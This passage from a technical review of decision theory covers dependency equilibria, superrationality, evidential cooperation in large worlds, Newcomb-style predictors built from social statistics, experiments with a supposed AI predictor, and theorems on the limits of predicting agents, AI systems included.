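Another sequence also ends in certain cooperation but favors defecting. Suppose mutual defection has probability 0.0001 and each mismatch 0.01. A defector's partner then cooperates 99% of the time, so defecting is worth about 2.98 and cooperating about 1.98. Defection here counts as one player's slip, whereas in the first sequence it counts as a sign that both players have reasoned differently. Since Spohn's definition requires only one suitable sequence, it shows that some belief about defectors would support cooperating, but not that players should hold that belief.

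Later mathematicians changed the definition. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, study these equilibria as solutions of polynomial equations, so they require all of a player's acts to be equally good in the limit. That condition excludes some Nash equilibria. In one game, Ann and Bob each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Ann gets 2 if both choose Bach and 1 if both choose Stravinsky, Bob's preferences are reversed, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing Bach is a Nash equilibrium, but it gives Ann 2, and no belief about Bob could make Stravinsky worth more than 1 to her. Portakal and Windisch therefore let the tables that approach the limit contain negative and even complex numbers. This restores the Nash equilibria of most games, but such tables cannot represent anyone's beliefs. Bouyer and colleagues avoid the difficulty by studying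 only tables without zeros, which excludes cases where both players are certain to cooperate.

### Players who would always be right

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) instead assumes what the missing probability would be. It extends the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium to simultaneous moves and assumes that the players predict each other correctly in every possible world, including those in which they choose differently. The idea grew out of Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the argument that if reasoning determines an answer to a symmetric game, all rational players will reach it, so each should pick the act that is best when everyone picks it.

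Fourny's procedure also works when the players' positions differ. It finds the payoff that each player can guarantee herself, discards every outcome that gives anyone less, and repeats this with the outcomes that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where only one player cooperates. Cooperating now guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

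One of his examples is asymmetric. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing C. Only D with A, F with B, and F with C give both players at least that much. With only these outcomes left, D guarantees the row player 6 and A guarantees the column player 8, so only D with A remains. The Nash equilibrium is F with C, which gives them 5 and 6 instead of 6 and 8.

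Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium and that no other outcome is better for everyone, provided that no player is indifferent between outcomes or chooses at random. Some games have none. He assumes that all players predict one another infallibly, so the dependence between them is symmetric even if their payoffs are not. He notes that the result also follows if the players merely believe this assumption, but all of them must believe it, as in the game between Peter and Mary. A row player who trusts the theory and chooses D gets only 4 if the column player chooses C. In *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (Fourny, 2018), he compares giving up the independence of players to giving up Euclid's parallel axiom.

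### Cooperating with strangers

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies dependency equilibria to agents who can never meet. A sufficiently large universe probably contains many agents who reason much as humans do but have different goals. If a person's decision to promote these agents' goals as well as her own is evidence that they will promote hers too, EDT may recommend it, even though neither side can influence the other.

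In one example, each player has one of two sets of values, with equal probability. A player who cooperates produces 2 units for every player. If she defects, she produces 3 for each player who shares her values, including herself, and nothing for the rest. Suppose all players make the same choice. With one other player, she can expect 4 units if she cooperates and 4.5 if she defects. With ten others, she can expect 22 if she cooperates and 18 if she defects. She gives up 1 unit by cooperating in both cases, but with ten others she gains far more from the cooperation of players who don't share her values.

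Treutlein also considers players who decide by some other procedure, so her choice gives no evidence about theirs. If half of the ten others decide this way, regardless of their values, cooperating is still better by 1.5. But if she thinks that everyone who shares her values reasons as she does, and only half of the rest do, defecting is better by 1. The better choice therefore depends on both how many players reason as she does and how they are distributed between those who share her values and those who don't.

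This model assumes a form of symmetry called anonymity, which means that exchanging any two players, along with their values, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Reciprocity therefore holds between players with the same values, but it need not hold between players with different values, because cooperation in one group may indicate cooperation in the other more strongly than the reverse. Treutlein also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how the others will act, and grants that this is too restrictive unless, for example, repeated interaction or mutual simulation produces such beliefs. He extends Spohn's proof to this setting, so a great many compromises count as equilibria, and he uses bargaining theory to choose among them.

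### Agents who learn how alike they are

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from learning agents instead of assuming a link between the players. Each agent predicts both its own future acts and what it will observe, using hypotheses about whole "universes" that contain the agent and its surroundings. Its own act can then be evidence about the other agents. Two AI systems might resemble each other because they share a base model or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a problem. An agent that knows it is facing an exact copy of itself cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

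Let w be the agent's initial probabilities. For a universe that combines its policy π with surroundings ν, Meulemans and colleagues define the degree of similarity as:

log [ w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

This measure of similarity is the logarithm of the ratio that measures statistical dependence between a prediction and a choice, so it is the same in both directions by definition. It can be proved that an agent whose initial probabilities favour simpler universes, in a precise sense due to Ray Solomonoff, always expects some similarity on average, because a universe of similar agents takes less information to describe. The existence of dependence is therefore proved, not assumed, but reciprocity is neither proved nor assumed. One agent may believe that the other resembles it while the other does not believe this, and a little similarity may fall well short of the 5/7 that EDT needs to cooperate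 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the agents' true similarities. They prove that in repeated games, agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their hypotheses include the universe they are actually in. Agents approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

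Acts of probability zero are a problem here too, because an agent that has settled on cooperating collects no evidence about what the others would do if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues build on an older theory of agents who do not model themselves, in which beliefs about untried acts can be false without any observation contradicting them. Such false beliefs do little harm in repeated games where everyone sees every move, because some Nash equilibrium would produce almost the same play. But agents who reason from similarity may cooperate, or keep defecting, solely because of an untested belief.

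## How close do real predictors come?

A modestly skilled predictor is enough to create a Newcomb problem, because evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree once its two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. Neal argues that a predictor could be this accurate using ordinary social statistics. But the predictor he describes would not be ideal, and designing it for equal accuracy moves it further from reciprocity in his example.

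### A predictor that uses only categories

Neal's predictor sorts people by facts such as their birthplace, whether they have taken a philosophy course, whether they are under 180 cm tall, and whether their brain volume exceeds 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories. The facts don't have to cause anyone's choice. For example, height probably has little influence on it, but shorter people are more often women, who may choose differently from men on average.

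For each category, let w be its share of the population and q the share of its members who take one box. The predictor measures both, then sets p, the probability with which it forecasts one box for a member of that category. Adding up over all categories gives its accuracies:

- P(S1 | A1) = sum of (w × q × p) / sum of (w × q)
- P(S2 | A2) = sum of (w × (1 − q) × (1 − p)) / sum of (w × (1 − q))

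In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in one where 55% do. Among 1,000 people, the larger category contains 40 one-boxers and 760 two-boxers, and the smaller contains 110 one-boxers and 90 two-boxers. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). It can make the two accuracies equal by also predicting one box for a random 13.9% of the larger category, which brings both to 77%, the highest equal value it can reach.

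The last row of the table adds a predictor designed for reciprocity instead. It predicts "one box" for a randomly chosen three quarters of the people in the smaller category and for nobody else. The first figure in each pair is for one box.

| How it forecasts | One-box forecasts | Correct forecasts | Accuracy by choice | Accuracy by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More popular option in each category | 200 | 870 | 0.73, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.95 |
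| Randomises for equal accuracy | 311 | 770 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.37, 0.95 |
| Randomises for reciprocity | 150 | 865 | 0.55, 0.92 | 0.55, 0.92 |

This predictor makes 100 fewer correct forecasts under equal accuracy, but only five fewer under reciprocity. However, under reciprocity it misses 45% of the one-boxers, and Youden's index, J, falls from 0.63 to 0.47. Under equal accuracy, J falls to 0.54.

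Randomising can produce odd forecasts. Suppose that a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and that everyone else takes both. The highest accuracy a predictor can reach equally for one-boxers and two-boxers is then about 94%. To reach it, the predictor has to predict one-boxing for a random 94% of the category, although most of its members take both boxes.

Using 20 facts instead of four gives more than a million categories, too many to measure one by one. Neal suggests estimating each person's probability of one-boxing with a statistical model that allows only simple interactions between the facts, then grouping people into categories by that estimate, such as 0 to 10% or 10 to 20%. A fresh sample then shows how many people in each category actually take one box, so the final figures remain valid even if the model is poor.

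The predictor would have to deceive people to collect the data. People's answers to a hypothetical question are a bad guide to what they do with real money, so it has to convince a sample of people that they are playing the real game, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past players and vouch for its record. What people do may also depend on the accuracy it claims, so it repeats this with new people until its actual accuracy matches its claim. Neal admits that there might be no accuracy above 50.05% at which the two match, but he thinks this is unlikely, and it would indeed be surprising.

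### When the agent can use the same figure

All this concerns R, the observer's figure. Neal also asks when the agent's own estimate, given what she knows about herself, would equal R. He works through scenarios in which R is 0.7. The agent starts with prior probabilities for the share of one-boxers in each category, discards any combination of shares that would make 70% accuracy impossible, and then treats her own choice as evidence about her category.

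If she knows her category, her estimate is exactly 0.7 when all the categories are the same size and her prior treats them alike. Neal's precise condition is that her prior stays the same if every category's label moves one place along and the last moves to the front. If she doesn't know the sizes, her prior for them needs the same symmetry. If she knows other things about herself, such as having a headache or having read Nozick, the symmetry must also hold for the groups those facts define. In each case, nothing she knows distinguishes one category from another, so learning which one she belongs to doesn't change her estimate.

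A different symmetry, between one-boxing and two-boxing, makes her estimate the same whichever option she takes, but it need not equal R. Suppose three categories contain 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, and she initially considers every share of one-boxers equally likely. Her estimate is then 0.644, 0.677 or 0.736, depending on her category. The average of these, weighted by category size, is 0.7. Someone who knows the three sizes but not which category is hers should also estimate 0.7, since she is most likely to be in the largest.

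Slight suspicions can make the predictor's expected accuracy depend on what the agent chooses. In one scenario with two equal categories, the agent starts out thinking that two-boxing is slightly more likely than one-boxing in her own category and slightly less likely in the other. She should then give the predictor a 62% chance of being right if she takes one box and a 75% chance if she takes two.

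Neal also describes an "impersonal" problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. Participants know that either 70% or 30% of people take one box, and the predictor fills every opaque box if the majority takes one box. For an observer who knows which majority there is, J is zero, because the predictor cannot tell any two people apart. But if the agent finds the two possibilities equally likely and considers herself typical, the probability that she takes one box and the predictor forecast it is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. The probability of a correct two-box forecast is also 0.35, and each kind of mismatch has probability 0.15. So for her the predictor has equal accuracy and meets the reciprocity condition, with all four accuracies at 0.7. The philosophy student was in the reverse position, since J was zero for her and high for the observer.

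### Can a Newcomb problem be real?

Several philosophers have doubted that anyone could face a Newcomb problem, and Neal quotes three of them. Mackie (1977) held that no conceivable situation satisfies everything that the story naturally implies. Ahmed (2014), discussing a predictor with 90% accuracy, called the situation science-fictional and said that no real person has ever faced it or ever will. Bermúdez (2018) argued that no real-life example proposed so far qualifies. He asked for a fully described problem, with a convincing explanation of how a rational agent could acquire the conditional probabilities it requires.

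Neal's scheme is mainly an answer to Bermúdez. It describes the predictor's procedure and derives the agent's probabilities from it. Its weak point is the agent's private knowledge, since few people could honestly say that nothing sets them apart from others in their category. Neal suggests that the predictor keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that traits that seem unusual are common within a category. These measures might not satisfy his strict requirement, but even in the scenario with the slight suspicions, the two accuracies add up to 1.37, so EDT and CDT still conflict.

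The scheme is a weaker reply to Mackie, who had a highly accurate predictor in mind. Neal agrees that categories cannot provide one, and thinks it would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. He also partly agrees with Ahmed. He expects practical, ethical and financial obstacles to prevent anyone from running the scheme, but he disagrees that it needs anything fantastic. He says it is an empirical question whether a real population would be predictable enough, and he thinks it is enough for his purposes that the case is easy to imagine. That is fair if the aim is to ask which choice would be rational, but it gives no reason to believe that any existing predictor is right 70% of the time.

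### People who think an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies based on Newcomb's problem, with 1,305 participants. In the main version, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. Participants learned that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the system had predicted they would take only Box B. They were not told how reliable the system was. In the control condition, a random device determined the contents.

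| Study | Participants | Condition | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI | 41.0% |
| | | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 2 | 601 | AI, no conversation | 45.0% |
| | | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% |
| | | Random generator, either version | 15.3% |
| 3 | 303 | AI, in written scenarios | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert, in written scenarios | 36.6% |
| | | No predictor, in written scenarios | 10.6% |

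In one scenario in the third study, a job-seeker was invited to interview at a second company. The first company had already decided whether to hire her, based on a prediction about whether she would interview elsewhere. Declining the second interview corresponded to taking one box.

None of the studies used a real predictor. In the first, the "AI" predicted that every participant would take one box. In the second, a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 talked with some participants for eight turns about how they make decisions and ended by claiming to know what they would do, but it made no prediction. The studies therefore measure how strongly people believe in a predictor, and the accuracy figures are the participants' guesses.

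Participants who took only one box earned $1 less than they would have by taking both. In the AI conditions of the first two studies combined, 42.9% took one box. If the system had predicted one box for everybody, their choices would have lowered average earnings by 10.7%, because each gave up $1 of a possible $4. If it had predicted two boxes for everybody, their choices would have lowered average earnings by 42.9%, because that $1 was all anyone could have earned.

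In the second study, after participants had chosen but before they saw what was in the box, Naito and Shirado asked them to imagine playing 100 times, starting afresh each time, and to say how often the system would predict the choice they had just made. The average answer was about 62 for the AI and 50 for the random generator. In the AI conditions, one-boxers' and two-boxers' answers did not differ significantly.

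Their model combines this belief, p, with a quantity q that they call internal coherence, the probability that a person does what she anticipates doing. With S for the sure $1 and L for the possible $3, the advantage of one box over two is:

- if q is 0: −S
- if q is 1: 2pL − L − S

The first line is the causal calculation and the second is the evidential one. For intermediate values of q, the model takes a weighted average of the probabilities of one-boxing from the two calculations. It makes more sense to read q as the weight a person gives to evidential reasoning than to take it literally, because a literal q of zero would mean that she always does the opposite of what she anticipates, which would be just as informative as always doing what she anticipates. The mixed model fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential model and clearly better than a purely causal one. The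 estimate of q was 0.68 in the AI conditions and 0.44 in the random ones, but these estimates were imprecise, with an 83% probability that q was higher in the AI conditions.

The model also assumes that the system predicts both options equally accurately. Each participant judged how often the system would predict the option she had taken, and the model applies her answer to the other option too. The second formula then favours one box only when p exceeds 2/3. At the average belief of 62%, taking one box has an expected value of $1.86 and taking two has an expected value of $2.14. Many participants who took one box may therefore have trusted the AI less than evidential reasoning requires with such small payoffs, unless they greatly underrated its accuracy when asked.

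### Accuracy from counts

An older experiment contains something closer to a real predictor. As Neal reports, Shafir and Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier answers, mostly in prisoner's dilemmas, and had predicted whether they would take one box or two. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers.

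Accuracy by prediction follows from these figures and the fact that 65% of participants took one box. The rule would have forecast one box for about 56% of participants. Of those forecasts, 82% would have been correct, compared with 56% of its two-box forecasts. Equal accuracy nearly holds, but reciprocity fails. J is 0.41, well above the 0.08 needed for EDT to recommend one box with these payoffs, 20 points for certain and perhaps 250 more. Neal warns, however, that the rule probably looks more accurate than it was, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people on whom they tested it. There were only 14 two-boxers, so one of them choosing differently would have moved that group's figure by several percentage points.

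The fourth study by Naito and Shirado shows how a record can improve without any skill. For five rounds the supposed AI forecast one box every time for 100 participants and two boxes every time for another 101, assigned at random. Participants saw the forecast and the outcome after each round. The share of forecasts that matched their choices rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The published rates imply roughly these counts for the last round:

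| | Takes one box | Takes two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of one box | 49 | 51 |
| Forecast of two boxes | 31 | 70 |

Accuracy by choice is about 61% for one-boxers and 58% for two-boxers, and accuracy by prediction is 49% for one-box forecasts and 69% for two-box forecasts. J is about 0.19, even though the forecasts were unrelated to the people who received them. Participants who kept finding Box B empty became more likely to take both boxes, which made the two-box forecast come true more often. An analyst who saw only this table could wrongly conclude that the predictor had foreseen their choices. A participant who remembered the earlier rounds would not make that mistake, because she could guess the next forecast regardless of her choice.

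### Players who learn from each other's moves

Such feedback can also make good prediction impossible. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2012) illustrate this with a game in which two players each show heads or tails once a day. One wins a prize if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The prizes vary with the outcome, for example an ice-cream cone for two heads and a milkshake for two tails. Neither player knows how much the other values each prize.

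If the player who wants a match expects tails, she shows tails. If her opponent predicts this, he shows heads, and her forecast is wrong. No pair of definite choices lets both players be right, so if both predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random. But a rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. This requires the values she places on the prizes to satisfy an equation that depends on her current forecast. Past play can produce only a limited number of forecasts, so the probability that her values satisfy any of the resulting equations is zero.

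This version of the argument covers players who ignore the future. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead, under the following conditions:

- The underlying game has two players and finitely many options, one player's gain is the other's loss, and every Nash equilibrium gives each option a positive probability.
- Before play starts, a single random draw from a continuous distribution shifts each payoff by a sufficiently small amount. Players know the distribution but see only their own payoffs.
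- Both players are perfectly rational, and both value future payoffs less than present ones, by any amount.
- They play the game over and over, see every past move, and base their forecasts of each other on those moves alone.

For almost every draw of the payoffs, it is then certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. To count as having learned, a player need only forecast the probabilities of the opponent's actions, and may sometimes forecast badly, as long as the average squared error shrinks to zero. A corollary covers any finite game with any number of players if the random shifts are normally distributed, but it establishes only a positive probability that someone fails to learn.

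The theorem does not apply to Newcomb's predictor, for two reasons. The predictor can examine the agent directly, whereas Foster and Young's players see only past moves, and an agent who plays only once does not adjust to earlier forecasts. Foster and Young also limit their result to forecasts by the players, so an outside observer may still find stable patterns in average behaviour. The observer's joint table could even satisfy reciprocity while the players continued to surprise each other.

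### A question that each predictor gets wrong

David Wolpert, Benford's co-author on Newcomb's paradox, has proved limits on prediction that apply even when no one is trying to defeat the predictor. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from the fact that any predictor is part of the universe it predicts. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simple definition of what it means for a device to infer a quantity. In each possible history of the universe, the device has some set-up, which includes the question put to it, and answers yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a set-up such that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value in every history with that set-up.

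Now let the quantity be the opposite of the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would need a set-up in which it answers yes exactly when the quantity is yes, which means exactly when it answers no. No such set-up exists, so every device fails to infer at least one quantity.

The proof requires that the device's answer be a fact about the same universe and that both answers be possible, but it makes no assumption about the laws of physics. Wolpert stresses that the limits would hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices with more computing power than any ordinary computer. According to *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, an earlier paper on such limits, they also apply to people using any aids they like. Neither an unlimited head start nor including the correct answer in the input would help.

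The theorem rules out a predictor that is guaranteed to be right about everything, but it allows one that is always right about which boxes an agent takes. In Newcomb's problem the agent never sees the forecast, so she can't use it to choose the opposite, and the predictor doesn't have to predict the quantity it would get wrong. That quantity becomes a problem only if the forecast leaks to an agent who wants to prove it wrong.

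### Agents in new settings

A predictor that has watched an agent in one setting may have to predict it in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what such a predictor could infer about an AI system. They assume that the system chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, which the predictor cannot see. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each option are correct in the original setting. The predictor knows how often each outcome followed each option in that setting. The new setting fixes one or more variables at known values.

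Their first theorem states exactly when the observer can rule out an option. In the simplest case, where the system receives no further information before choosing and utility lies between 0 and 1, the observer can rule out option e if some other option d satisfies:

P(z) × U(d, z) > P(z) × U(e, z) + 1 − P(z)

Here z is the fixed value, P(z) is how often it occurred in the original setting (assumed the same under both options), and U(d, z) is the average utility of d in those cases. The system's experience with z determines its model's predictions only for the cases in which z occurred naturally. For all other cases, the model might predict any utility from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is therefore the lowest value the system could give d, and the right-hand side is the highest it could give e.

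Bellot and colleagues apply this to a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, 40% of patients had a certain blood-pressure reading. Among them, the first treatment worked half the time and the second always worked. If a drug then gave every patient that reading, the system might value the second treatment at as little as 0.4 and the first at as much as 0.8, so the observer couldn't tell which it would choose. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out the first treatment only if more than two thirds of the original patients had the reading.

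Watching the system in several settings narrows the range. But another theorem shows that past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer and the system know only that some part of the environment will work differently, not how. Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, which widens the range. For example, if the system's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the second treatment's worst-case disadvantage grows from 0.4 to about 0.55.

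These bounds apply to what behaviour alone can establish, so they don't measure how often anyone predicts real AI systems correctly. A predictor might also know something about how the system works inside, and Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of the causal structure tightens the bounds. They assume that agents weigh each option by the effects of choosing it, as CDT does, so an agent of this kind that understood Newcomb's problem would always take both boxes. This assumption leaves out the main source of doubt in that problem, which is that a predictor facing a stranger doesn't know whether she reasons that way. A long record of her ordinary decisions might not reveal it, because EDT and CDT agree in most of them.
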